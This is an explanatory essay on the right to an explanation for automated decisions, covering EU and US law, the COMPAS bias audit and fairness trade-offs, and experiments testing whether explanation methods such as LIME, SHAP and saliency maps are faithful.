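Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no such right. They think an explanation is usually superfluous, impossible to obtain, or worse than other ways of getting what people want from it. They concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they think these cases are too rare and scattered to support a right.

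How rarely an explanation reveals a mistake that an audit would miss is partly a factual question. Errors in a person's own record are a likely source of such mistakes. An auditor who examines thousands of refusals may find that a model treats one group worse than another, but can't know that a particular applicant paid the bill her file lists as missed. The applicant knows she paid it, but will think to mention it only if somebody tells her that the bill affected the decision.

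### Whether people are any easier to see through

Another objection is that nobody demands this much of human decision-makers. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, point out that decisions about loans or reoffending often depend on hunches that the decision-maker can't put into words. They quote a researcher who thinks human credit checkers decide largely on first impressions and favour a well-groomed applicant over an unshaven one. A loan officer is unlikely to give that as the reason, and may not be aware of it.

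One experiment shows how easily people can be wrong about their own reasons. Researchers asked participants to pick the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to justify their choice. Most didn't notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but think it should entitle people to the kind of reasons they give each other, often a few sentences about the factor that mattered most. Demanding the inner workings of a neural network would set a standard that no judge meets, and most people couldn't use such an explanation.

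Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, replies that giving a reason for a past decision also commits the speaker to deciding similar cases the same way. A loan officer who says she refused somebody over missed payments is under some pressure, from herself and from colleagues, to treat the next applicant with missed payments the same way. Her stated reason may have been a poor account of her thinking at the time, but it becomes a better guide to what she does afterwards. A post-hoc explanation has no such effect on the model it explains. If LIME attributes a refusal to missed payments, the model will process the next application as it would have anyway.

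Peters claims only that people are sometimes more transparent than software because giving a reason can commit them to acting on it. Officials can also forget their reasons or lie about them. But the difference matters for accountability, since a person who receives a machine's "reason" may assume that somebody is committed to acting on it.

The comparison with humans also weakens the moral argument less than it seems to. If loan officers give no reason beyond a hunch, their applicants have the same complaint as Bax, and Vredenburgh intends the right to cover them too. Some human decision-makers already have to give reasons. In the UK, for example, an employer must state its reasons for a dismissal if the employee asks.

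### What the GDPR promised

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, led to a dispute over whether the law already recognises such a right. The dispute concerned three passages. Article 22 restricts decisions that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects. If such a decision is allowed because a contract requires it or the person has consented, that person can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. The article does not mention an explanation. Recital 71, part of the law's introductory text, mentions "an explanation of the decision reached", but recitals are not binding. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

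Goodman and Flaxman's *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* brought the phrase to wide attention. They first wrote that the law would effectively create such a right, then wrote in a later version that it "may" do so.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) answered in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of a specific decision. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general, which an organisation can do before anyone applies, from explaining why a particular person got a particular result, which it can normally do only after the decision.

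They read Articles 13 to 15 as covering only the general description, which they called a "right to be informed". An earlier draft of the law had included a right to have specific decisions explained, and because the binding text left it out, they inferred that lawmakers had dropped it on purpose. They regretted this, warning that the GDPR might prove toothless and proposing changes to strengthen it.

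Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, thought both sides had paid too little attention to the words "meaningful information". In these articles, the information has to be meaningful to the data subject, who is probably not an engineer. They proposed to test an explanation by what it enables her to do. At a minimum, she should understand the decision well enough to use her other rights, for instance to contest it or to work out whether she has a discrimination claim. A general description of the system will often fail that test.

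They had a tactical reason for preferring this test to one based on autonomy or dignity. People disagree about how much explanation their dignity requires, and a concrete interest such as trade secrecy tends to outweigh a vague one. They also accepted that some technologies might be unable to pass the test, in which case organisations could not lawfully use them for these decisions.

The duties covered only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and that word was a problem for everyone in the dispute. If a clerk who approves every score without reading it counts as human involvement, a company could avoid the duties by hiring one. Selbst and Powles noted that European data protection authorities had rejected this reading in draft guidance, which required the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result.

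### How the Court of Justice answered

The Court of Justice of the European Union first considered who makes the decision. SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, supplies scores to lenders, who decide whether to grant loans. An applicant could therefore get no explanation from either, because the lender doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score and SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing. The Court closed this gap on 7 December 2023. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) summarises the judgment as bringing an outside agency's score under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. That still leaves out lenders for whom the score is a minor consideration.

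What the explanation had to contain remained unsettled. According to Górski, an appeal court in Amsterdam had required companies to disclose only the weight each factor carries across all cases. The Advocate General in the SCHUFA case, who advises the EU Court of Justice, thought people should also get the reasons for their own result.

The Court ruled on the question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the case that arose from CK's dispute over her €10 phone contract. It first considered the wording of the law, which didn't settle the matter because "meaningful" has different shades of meaning in the EU's languages. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, describes how the Court then turned to the purpose of the information. People need it to give their point of view and contest the decision, and they can't do that well without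 an explanation. The Court therefore concluded that the right to meaningful information is a right to an explanation.

This is close to what Selbst and Powles argued in 2017. The Court of Justice held that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The word "actually" seems to exclude a plausible account of how credit scoring usually works. It may also cause problems for post-hoc methods that only approximate the model, though the Court did not rule on any particular method.

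The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so handing over the algorithm is not enough. The Court held that a detailed description of every step of the calculation fails for the same reason.

The Court's press release says only that counterfactual explanations "could in particular be appropriate", although the commentary presents them as a requirement. A company may therefore be able to meet the duty in another way.

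Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company can't decide that for itself and must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. A country also can't pass a law that generally denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake. CK therefore gained an independent body that could look at the secret material on her behalf, which is an advantage even if she couldn't understand the material herself, but she did not gain an automatic right to see how much each fact counted.

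### Two newer European rights

Since the GDPR, the EU has passed two more laws that entitle people to explanations, the AI Act and a revised Consumer Credit Directive. They differ most in what triggers the right to an explanation.

| Law | When the right applies | What the person can ask for | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and expected consequences | May 2018 |
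| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, and the person thinks that its legal or similarly significant effects harm her health, safety or fundamental rights | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | August 2026 in the Act as adopted |

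The credit directive has the lowest threshold. Automated processing only has to be "involved", so a lender can't avoid the duty by having an employee make the final decision. The applicant can also give her point of view and ask the lender to review the decision. CK would probably have gained little from the directive, because an ordinary monthly phone contract isn't a loan.

Article 86 also covers decisions in which people take part, and its wording covers more than the model. In a case like Louis's, the main elements of the decision should include both the score and the minimum the management company had set.

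Credit scoring is one of the Act's high-risk uses, but Górski argues that refused borrowers can't rely on Article 86. The article applies only where no other EU law provides the right to an explanation, and the credit directive does. If Górski is correct, Article 86 will matter mainly in other areas, such as employment or public benefits.

In June 2026, the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, on enforcement and remedies, so the delay doesn't by itself settle when the right begins. But the right and the delayed rules are linked in practice. Sovrano and colleagues describe three layers of duties in the Act. A system's maker must document the system's design and performance, the maker must tell organisations that use the system how to interpret its output, and those organisations must then explain their decisions to the people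 affected. A bank or employer without the first two kinds of information will find it hard to provide the third.

### The American list of reasons

The United States has required lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s, long before LIME and SHAP existed. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an applicant must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. The invented applicant's notice would have to mention her missed payments.

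The duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, advised lenders that they could not use the excuse that their algorithm was too complex to understand. An agency can withdraw such guidance, but the duty to state the principal reasons would remain because it comes from the regulation.

Vredenburgh cites laws like this as evidence that institutions can bear the burden of explaining themselves. The American notice is easy to provide partly because it requires little detail. An institution can name a factor, such as length of residence, without saying how the factor counted against the applicant or what would have been enough. The institution also need not defend its use of that factor, so the notice provides much less than the normative explanation that Vredenburgh thinks people are owed.

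Some states have gone further. California's privacy rules cover significant decisions about housing, employment, education and health care as well as financial services. From January 2027, businesses that use automated technology to replace or largely replace human judgement in these decisions must, on request, explain the logic that produced a person's result and how the business used that result. This threshold is closer to the GDPR's "solely" than to the credit directive's "involved", so many cases will again depend on how much humans took part in the decision.

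Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required an organisation that used a high-risk system to make an unfavourable decision about someone to tell them the principal reasons and how the system had contributed. The organisation also had to let them correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed the Act in 2025, before it took effect.

### Explanation and justification

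Some lawyers doubt that the technical methods can supply what these laws require. According to Sovrano and colleagues, engineers tend to think of an explanation as a description of an algorithm, while lawmakers see it as a means of holding organisations to account and protecting people's rights.

Górski sharpens this criticism by distinguishing how somebody reached a decision from how they justify it. Someone who loses a court case wants to know which facts the judge accepted, which law applied, and how these led to the ruling. She doesn't want a record of the judge's brain activity or passing moods. Górski thinks methods such as LIME and SHAP offer something like a record of brain activity. A bank that passes on their output may formally comply with the law while giving the customer nothing she can use, which he calls a "regulatory fiction".

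He supports this with research he took part in. Lawyers were unsure what to make of passages in which the words that had most influenced a classifier were highlighted. Tax lawyers found technical explanations completely unlike the arguments they normally worked with. These studies show that the format was unfamiliar to lawyers, but not that a bank couldn't translate the same information into a plain sentence, as the US notices do.

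Górski proposes that the bank justify its decision as a court would, by setting out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and arguing from them to the result. He also refers to European guidelines under which the organisation should say why it considers each category of data relevant. In the case of the invented applicant, the bank would have to justify using a payment she missed three years ago. Vredenburgh's normative explanations involve much the same kind of justification.

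The danger is that a lender can write a good justification for a decision it reached on other grounds, as the manager in the invented example did when he cited heavy debts. Górski suggests that language models could eventually draft justifications from the details of the case and the output of technical explainers. He recognises that such models invent facts, and would constrain them with rules written by experts. But even a justification with no factual errors could give reasons that played no part in the refusal.

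The standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* guards against this by requiring the company to describe what it actually did. A lender that met both standards would tell the applicant that her missed payments led to the refusal, and argue that missed payments are a fair reason to refuse somebody. She could dispute either claim. Swartout's XPLAIN came close to this in medicine, since the reasons it gave doctors had helped to produce the program.

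Courts have another safeguard that lenders mostly lack. A judge's reasons are public, other judges can overturn a ruling that doesn't follow from them, and lawyers can cite them in later cases. These reasons bind in roughly the way Peters thinks a person's stated reasons do. A lender's letter goes only to the applicant, who won't find out if the lender approves somebody else with the same missed payments the next day.

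## The view that explaining single decisions is the wrong kind of transparency

Some critics think that even accurate, clear explanations would leave some of the worst faults hidden, because each explanation covers only one decision. They would rather have people with the necessary time and skill examine whole systems.

### What thousands of COMPAS scores showed

In 2016, the American investigative news organisation ProPublica compared defendants' COMPAS scores with what they went on to do. Florida has strong open-records laws, so ProPublica's reporters could request the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters matched the people scored before trial with court and jail records, then looked for a new arrest within two years. They counted any score above "low" (5 or more out of 10)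 as a prediction of a new arrest.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, rated low | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, rated higher-risk | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, rated low | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, rated higher-risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| False-positive rate (share of people with no new arrest whom COMPAS rated higher-risk) | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False-negative rate (share of people with a new arrest whom COMPAS rated low) | 27.99% | 47.72% |
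| Share of higher-risk ratings that came true | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be rated higher risk. White defendants who did reoffend were more likely than their black counterparts to be rated lower risk.

No explanation of one person's score could have shown this. A faithful explanation might have told one of the 805 Black defendants whom COMPAS rated too high that his age and previous arrests raised his score, and both facts could have been correct. He couldn't have known that the prediction was wrong until two years later, when 349 white defendants could say the same of theirs, and any imperfect score gets some people wrong. To find the gap, he would have needed the race, score and later record of thousands of other people. Even the explanations of all 805 scores wouldn't have been enough, because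 the error rate also depends on the 990 Black defendants whom COMPAS correctly rated low.

Publishing the formula would not have revealed the gap either, since a formula doesn't include what later happened to the people it scored. Anyone can read the short rule lists that CORELS learned from the same county's records, yet they have a similar gap.

### Why both sides had their figures right

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, later renamed equivant, reanalysed the data and rejected the finding of racial bias outright in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued from the bottom row of the table, which shows that a higher-risk rating proved correct about equally often for both groups. This condition, called predictive parity, lets a judge take the rating to mean much the same thing whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica answered that the score looks very different to defendants it wrongly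 classed as future criminals.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that no imperfect score could have satisfied both sides, because the two groups had different rearrest rates (51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants in this data). Suppose, for example, that in both groups a score flags 60% of the people who will be rearrested, and that 60% of its flags are correct.

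| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 50 | 25 |
| Of these, flagged | 30 | 15 |
| People with no new arrest | 50 | 75 |
| Of these, flagged | 20 | 10 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 13% |

Group A has twice as many correct flags. If 40% of flags are wrong in both groups, Group A must also have twice as many wrong ones, and these fall on fewer people (50 rather than 75). The general formula is

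FPR = [p / (1 − p)] · [(1 − PPV) / PPV] · (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates, p is the share of the group with a new arrest, and PPV is the share of flags that are correct. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, they can't have the same FPR. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a related result. As Chouldechova summarises it, a score can't mean the same risk in both groups and also give both groups the same average score among people who reoffend and among people who don't.

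How much the gap matters depends on what a court does with the score. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone rated higher-risk a longer penalty. If the penalty were ten months longer, Black defendants with no new arrest would serve about two months more on average than white defendants with no new arrest. If a high score led to help instead, the same gap would favour the Black defendants. Without the audit, few people would have known that there was a choice to make about which kind of equality a court owes people. The theorem can't settle that choice because, as Chouldechova stresses, fairness is a social and ethical concept.

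ProPublica published its data, so others could check and reuse it. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the data to test COMPAS on Hispanic defendants. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports a mistake in how ProPublica built the dataset, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake had little effect on the false-positive rates, so the main finding stands. But it did affect the share of ratings that came true, the figure Northpointe relied on.

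### People who can't use an explanation

In 2017, while lawyers argued over whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, Edwards and Veale asked in *Slave to the Algorithm?* whether such a right was worth having. They compared it with consent to privacy policies. The law treats a ticked box as an informed choice, although hardly anyone reads the policy and nobody can negotiate it. They feared that explanations would lead to a similar "transparency fallacy", because most people lack the time, money and expertise to use them.

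People affected by an algorithmic decision often want something other than an explanation. Edwards and Veale give the example of Mario Costeja González, who went to the EU's Court of Justice because a Google search for his name led to an old newspaper page about a debt he had long since repaid. He wanted the link removed and apparently had no interest in why Google's algorithm ranked it so high.

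Their other objection is that data protection law gives rights to individuals, while algorithms typically do harm by how they classify groups. The law would have been little use against COMPAS, since the scores were officially only advice to a judge. Edwards and Veale still accept that an explanation may help somebody overturn a credit refusal. In a follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they asked whether the law should move towards a "right to better decisions".

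Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* (2018) argues more broadly that seeing inside a system does not amount to understanding it or being able to govern it. It lists ten limitations of transparency. One, in Edwards and Veale's summary, is the burden on individuals, who must find the information, interpret it and work out whether it matters, and then discover that they have little power to change anything. Mary Louis did not need an explanation to discover that. *Transparent to whom?* similarly concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience for what is revealed about it.

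The free expert help Vredenburgh proposes would partly answer this objection. An adviser could read the letter, spot a legal claim and write to the lender. But an adviser who sees one file at a time can't detect a pattern like the one in Broward County.

### Checking a rule that stays secret

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that even if an institution publishes its rule, a person can still wonder whether it used that rule in her case or whether an official singled her out. Some rules also have to stay partly secret. If a tax authority published exactly how it picks returns to audit, tax cheats would adjust theirs to avoid an audit.

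The researchers therefore aim for what they call procedural regularity, which means that an institution announces a set of rules and applies them consistently in every case. They argue that cryptography can prove this without full disclosure. For the toy lender, it might work like this:

1. Before it takes any applications, the lender publishes a commitment to its scoring rule. This is a string of characters calculated from the rule. Nobody can work out the rule from the string, and the lender can't later substitute a different rule that fits it.
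2. For each application, it commits in the same way to the data it used.
3. With each decision, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof. Anyone can check from this that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives that decision, but the check reveals nothing else about the rule.
4. If a dispute reaches court, the judge can order the lender to reveal the rule and can confirm that it matches the commitment.

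Suppose the manager approves a friend who also scored 0.3. He could not produce a valid proof for that approval. A right to explanation would probably not expose him, because the refused applicant never sees the friend's file and the friend has no reason to complain. Kroll and colleagues argue that any scheme in which people check only their own decisions misses both exceptions made in a person's favour and discrimination, which an examiner can find only by comparing people.

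"Accountable Algorithms" uses as its main example the US diversity visa lottery, where applicants have to trust that the draw was random. Publishing the program's code wouldn't prove that officials had run it honestly, and the paper describes how to redesign the lottery so that they could prove it.

Proving that a lender applied its rule consistently doesn't show that the rule is good, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. They would also have institutions prove some facts about the rule itself, such as that a credit model ignores race, but such a model can still rely on proxies for race. The proof also doesn't verify the data. If the lender's file wrongly lists a payment as missed, a refusal based on that record will be a mistake even though the proof is valid.

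### When several organisations make one decision

An explanation usually comes from the last organisation in a chain, such as the bank or landlord that sends the decision letter. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, point out that this organisation often lacks the evidence it needs. The model, the data, the business rules and the software around them may each belong to a different company.

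Suppose an applicant sends a bank her payslips. One company's software reads the documents, another company calculates a score, and the bank sets the threshold. The software misreads her monthly income of £2,400 as £240. The scoring company accurately explains that a low income reduced her score, and the bank repeats this in its refusal letter. The explanation is true of the scoring model, but the refusal came from the misreading, which the bank and the scoring company may not know about. The applicant could catch the mistake if the letter gave the income figure, but not if it mentioned only a low income.

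Reconstructing a single decision later can be impossible. According to Jankov and Piernot, companies often record what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, the settings, the thresholds or the documents the system looked up. Suppliers also update their models, so a system that passed a test in spring may behave differently by autumn.

Contracts can make this worse. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that companies that develop AI systems have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use them, which are often less powerful and less able to spot the risks. The committee wants whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it, and wants a new regulator to enforce this.

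### Five other ways to examine a system

| Method | What somebody does | What it can show that explaining one decision can't |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome audit | Compares many decisions with what happened afterwards | Error rates that differ between groups |
| Test by outsiders | Tries many inputs that differ in one respect | Different treatment of otherwise similar cases |
| Impact assessment | Sets out, before use, what the system is for and whom it might harm | Whether the organisation had a good reason to use the system at all |
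| Public register | Lists the systems an institution uses and the checks on each | That a system exists, even to people who didn't know it had assessed them |
| Log | Records the data, model version and settings behind each decision | Whether the system changed between one person's application and another's |

Edwards and Veale describe one test by an outsider, Latanya Sweeney's study of Google's advertising. Sweeney searched for 2,184 names associated with Black or white people and recorded the adverts that appeared on two websites. On one of them, a name associated with Black people was 25% more likely to bring up an advert suggesting an arrest record. A person who saw one such advert couldn't have known that it was part of a pattern. But Sweeney couldn't tell whether Google, the advertisers or the people clicking on the adverts had caused the pattern.

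Registers and impact assessments come earlier in the process. Edwards and Veale mention a 2013 inventory of more than 500 models that the UK government relied on, along with their quality checks. They also cite the GDPR's requirement for impact assessments, which applies even if nobody complains. The more worried people in Schmude and colleagues' interviews asked what the institution intended, and an assessment could answer that question. But it is the institution's own account, so it needs a sceptical reader.

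Logs have a similar weakness. Kroll and colleagues warn that a log alone doesn't guarantee that the program did what the log records. A commitment published at the time would at least stop the organisation from rewriting the log later.

Some researchers would make testing the main safeguard. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) want qualified experts to check a system's predictions against real outcomes and certify its performance, instead of attempting post-hoc explanations. People already rely on this kind of assurance for many things. Edwards and Veale point out that most of us don't understand our cars, and that we trust a solicitor because of her qualifications and insurance.

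Outcome audits take a long time, though, and they depend on access. Julia Angwin, whose team did the COMPAS investigation, recalls in The Markup's *Investigations and Tools* that it took two years. The team got the scores only because a public body held them. Unlike a public body, a private lender has no duty to give journalists its data, so an audit of its refusals would normally need its cooperation or a regulator with the power to demand the data. An audit in one place also doesn't establish how accurate a tool is elsewhere. Severson (2026), in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, had to examine the tool's accuracy again for a jail in New Mexico.

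### What an audit leaves out

One objection is that an audit gives a refused applicant no reasons and may not catch a mistake in her own file. A certificate doesn't help her either if the system decided her case wrongly.

ProPublica's reporters checked a random sample of 400 cases and found that 15 of them (3.75%) had a COMPAS score matched with the wrong criminal record, usually because of a misspelt name or wrong date of birth. Such errors are tolerable in an audit, since 15 bad matches in 400 won't create a gap between 45% and 23%. But if a court or lender made the same mistake, each of the 15 people would have a serious grievance. Kroll and colleagues accept that a transparent rule is no substitute for reviewing particular decisions.

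Audits and explanations of single decisions can also complement each other. An audit like Sweeney's finds a gap but not its cause, and engineers with access to the system could then use explanation methods to look for the input responsible. A run of odd refusal letters can also give a regulator a reason to start an audit. The regulator would still need the audit, because the letters cover only applicants the lender refused.

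*Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), from the American digital rights group EFF, argues for both. It calls for impact assessments and due process, and for the systems that governments use for important decisions to be explainable and auditable.

An audit can improve the explanation of a single score. ProPublica found that 61.2% of men whom COMPAS rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women with the same rating. A judge given one woman's score and an accurate list of everything that raised it would not learn this unless someone added the audit's result.

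## Do explanations describe how the decision was made?

An explanation is a claim about how the system works, and it can be false. An applicant who reads that her missed payments led to the refusal can't check this herself, so somebody else has to test the method that produced the explanation. An audit of outcomes, by contrast, can find a fault even if nobody knows how the system works.

Whether an explanation looks right is a bad test of whether it is true, because people compare it with the reasons they would have had themselves, and the model may have used others. LIME showed that the faulty husky classifier was relying on snow, an explanation that looked absurd but was correct. If LIME had highlighted the animal's muzzle instead, most people would have accepted a false explanation.

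An accurate explanation can look wrong even when the model is sound. Afroogh and colleagues point out that attribution methods often highlight "suppressor variables", which have no statistical relation to the outcome but improve the model's predictions. For example, a model might detect fever from a skin sensor that also reads higher in a warm room. Room temperature has nothing to do with whether the patient is ill, but the model needs it to correct the reading. A doctor who saw room temperature near the top of the list of important factors might think something had gone wrong.

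Evidence of faithfulness has to come from an experiment. There are four common kinds:

| What the researchers do | What should happen if the explanation is faithful |
|---|---|
| Explain a simple model whose workings they already know | The explanation names the inputs that the model uses |
| Scramble the model | The explanation changes |
| Change an input that the explanation ranked as important | The output changes |
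| Add an irrelevant cue that changes the output | The explanation mentions the cue |

All of these methods are better at catching false explanations than at confirming true ones. Changing inputs one at a time can also mislead. The toy lender refuses the neighbour who has neither a stable job nor a clean record, and it would still refuse him if only one of those facts changed. A tester who looked only at the decision would wrongly conclude that neither fact mattered.

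### Scrambling the model

A saliency map is a feature attribution for a photograph. It highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) worried that researchers were choosing between methods for making these maps by how good the maps looked. They took a network trained to recognise objects and replaced its learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working backwards, and made a new map at each stage. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so a faithful map should have looked completely different from the original.

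The maps from two of the methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed. The maps did change for plain gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to each pixel, and for GradCAM. The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how one compared the maps. The outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of scrambling, but the pattern of which pixels counted for or against the answer had disappeared almost at once, a change that someone just looking at the pictures would have missed.

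In a second experiment, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images and trained new networks on them. These networks could only memorise the shuffled labels, so they reproduced more than 95% of them but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the network's answer, although the network had never learned what a zero looks like.

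The failing maps had seemed convincing partly because they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a photograph without using any model. When a map outlines a bird, people naturally think that the network recognised the bird by its shape.

Later researchers found problems with the tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) notes that Integrated Gradients passes if the comparison keeps the plus and minus signs, and argues that a method can fail even if its output depends on the model. So failing in 2018 didn't prove that a method was worthless. Researchers still routinely use scrambling to check new methods, for example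 in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

### When methods disagree

Explanation methods can also disagree about the same prediction, which is another reason for caution. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two of them almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

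Almost none of the data scientists minded that the numbers differed, because different methods measure different things. In the toy example, the applicant's payment record counted for 0.25 in the SHAP explanation and about 0.5 in LIME's. They cared more about whether the methods produced the same top features, in the same order and with the same direction. One recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial under one method and against it under another.

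The researchers then measured how much six methods disagreed, including LIME and a version of SHAP. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, which had seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods tended to rank the inputs in opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on German credit data, which had 20 inputs, and worse still on news articles, where for most pairs fewer than one in ten of the top words had the same rank in both explanations. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches of a photograph mattered.

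Researchers showed conflicting explanations to 25 people who worked or did research in the field and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know.

Disagreement between explanation methods shows that they aren't interchangeable, but not which one is wrong, or whether any is. Agreement doesn't show that they are right either. In one case from the German credit data, *XALIGN* (2026) found that three attribution methods agreed while rules extracted from the same model indicated the opposite. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This would spare users the conflict, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

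A single method can also give different explanations for the same decision. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), researchers sorted one input, age, into bands without changing the classifier. Depending on the set-up, SHAP values changed greatly in 45% to 94% of cases, although the predicted class stayed the same. In four of the six set-ups, LIME's value for age changed no more than it did between repeated runs of LIME. LIME was also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP across repeated runs.

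### How much an explanation rules out

These experiments test particular methods on particular models. Günther and colleagues ask more generally when an explanation can support any conclusion about cases other than the one it explains. People use explanations to draw such conclusions. An applicant may conclude that a slightly higher income would help her, or that the lender would refuse anybody else with missed payments.

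Their answer starts from what the applicant knows beforehand. Let F be the set of all models that the lender might be using, as far as she can tell. Let f be the model it really uses and x<sub>0</sub> her own data. Once she learns her score, the models that remain possible are

F<sub>predict</sub> = { g in F : g(x<sub>0</sub>) = f(x<sub>0</sub>) }

She then receives an explanation, E(f, x<sub>0</sub>). The models that remain possible now are

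F<sub>explain</sub> = { g in F : g(x<sub>0</sub>) = f(x<sub>0</sub>) and E(g, x<sub>0</sub>) = E(f, x<sub>0</sub>) }

Making the second set smaller than the first isn't enough, because the applicant may still learn nothing she can use. A decision tree's score is constant between its cut-off points, so its slope is zero for almost everyone. If the applicant learns that her slope is zero, she can rule out trees with a cut-off at exactly her income, but not trees with a cut-off one penny higher.

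The definition therefore looks at other people. Draw a random sample S of n other applicants, and consider every list of scores that the remaining models could give them. An explanation is informative if there is some chance of drawing a sample for which it shortens the collection of possible lists:

Pr( F<sub>explain</sub> restricted to S ⊊ F<sub>predict</sub> restricted to S ) > 0

If the explanation is uninformative, any scores that the other applicants could have had before she read it, they could still have afterwards.

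The toy lender's explanation passes the test. Suppose the applicant knows only that the lender has a fixed answer, approve or refuse, for each of the four combinations of job and payment record. There are 16 possible rules. Her refusal rules out eight, and learning that a clean record would have got her approved rules out four more. The remaining four give different results for people without a stable job, which is why her explanation didn't show how the lender would decide her neighbour's case.

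Things change when an input can take any value. Suppose a different lender uses only income. An applicant earns £30,000 and scores 0.40, and the explanation is that her score is rising by 0.01 per extra £1,000. She would probably expect to reach 0.50, enough for approval, at £40,000. But write t for the number of extra thousands, and consider

score = 0.40 + 0.01t + ct²

Every curve of this form has the same height and the same slope at £30,000, whatever the value of c.

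| Income | c = 0 | c = −0.002 | c = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| £35,000 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| £40,000 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

With a larger c, the curves separate within £100. More complicated smooth curves can match this applicant's score and slope while passing through any list of scores for any number of other applicants. The explanation is true, but it doesn't support any conclusion about anyone else.

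A limit on how fast the curve's slope can change helps here. If the slope can't change by more than 0.0002 for each £1,000 of income, the score at £40,000 has to be within 0.01 of the expected 0.50. A limit on how steep the curve can be isn't enough, because the curve can still bend sharply just beyond her income.

Günther and colleagues prove results of this kind for four sorts of explanation:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
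|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the slope for each input) | Any smooth function, even one with limited slope | The slope and its rate of change both have limits |
| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a limit |
| Anchor with some exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a limit |
| Anchor with no exceptions | – | The model is a decision tree, however deep |
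| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth has a limit, or the slope has one and the lender also reports the counterfactual's score |
| Counterfactual that is certainly the nearest | – | The model is a tree of any depth or any continuous function |

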